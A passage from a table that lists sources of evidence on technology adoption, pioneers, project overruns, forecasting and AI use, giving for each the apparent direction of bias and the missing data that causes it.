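| Adoption across countries | New technologies seem to spread too fast | Failed technologies and very late adopters are missing |
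| Surveys of AI users | AI's lead over older technologies looks too large | Occasional users count as much as heavy ones |
| Databases of surviving firms | Pioneers look too successful | Failed pioneers are missing |
| Reconstructed histories of markets | Pioneers still look somewhat too successful | Products that never found a market are missing |
| Cold War technology races | Leads over the closest rival probably look too short | Both superpowers wanted every technology on the list |
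| Project records | Overruns probably look too small | Cancelled and badly documented projects are missing |
| Recounts of disruption cases | The theory looks too accurate | Its supporters chose the cases |
| Recounts of alleged false alarms | Unclear | Warnings that everyone accepted and false alarms that everyone forgot are both missing |
| Histories of ambitious research fields | Success looks too likely | Failed fields are missing |
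| Lists of mathematical conjectures | The current rate of solutions looks too low | Almost all the data come from before AI could help |
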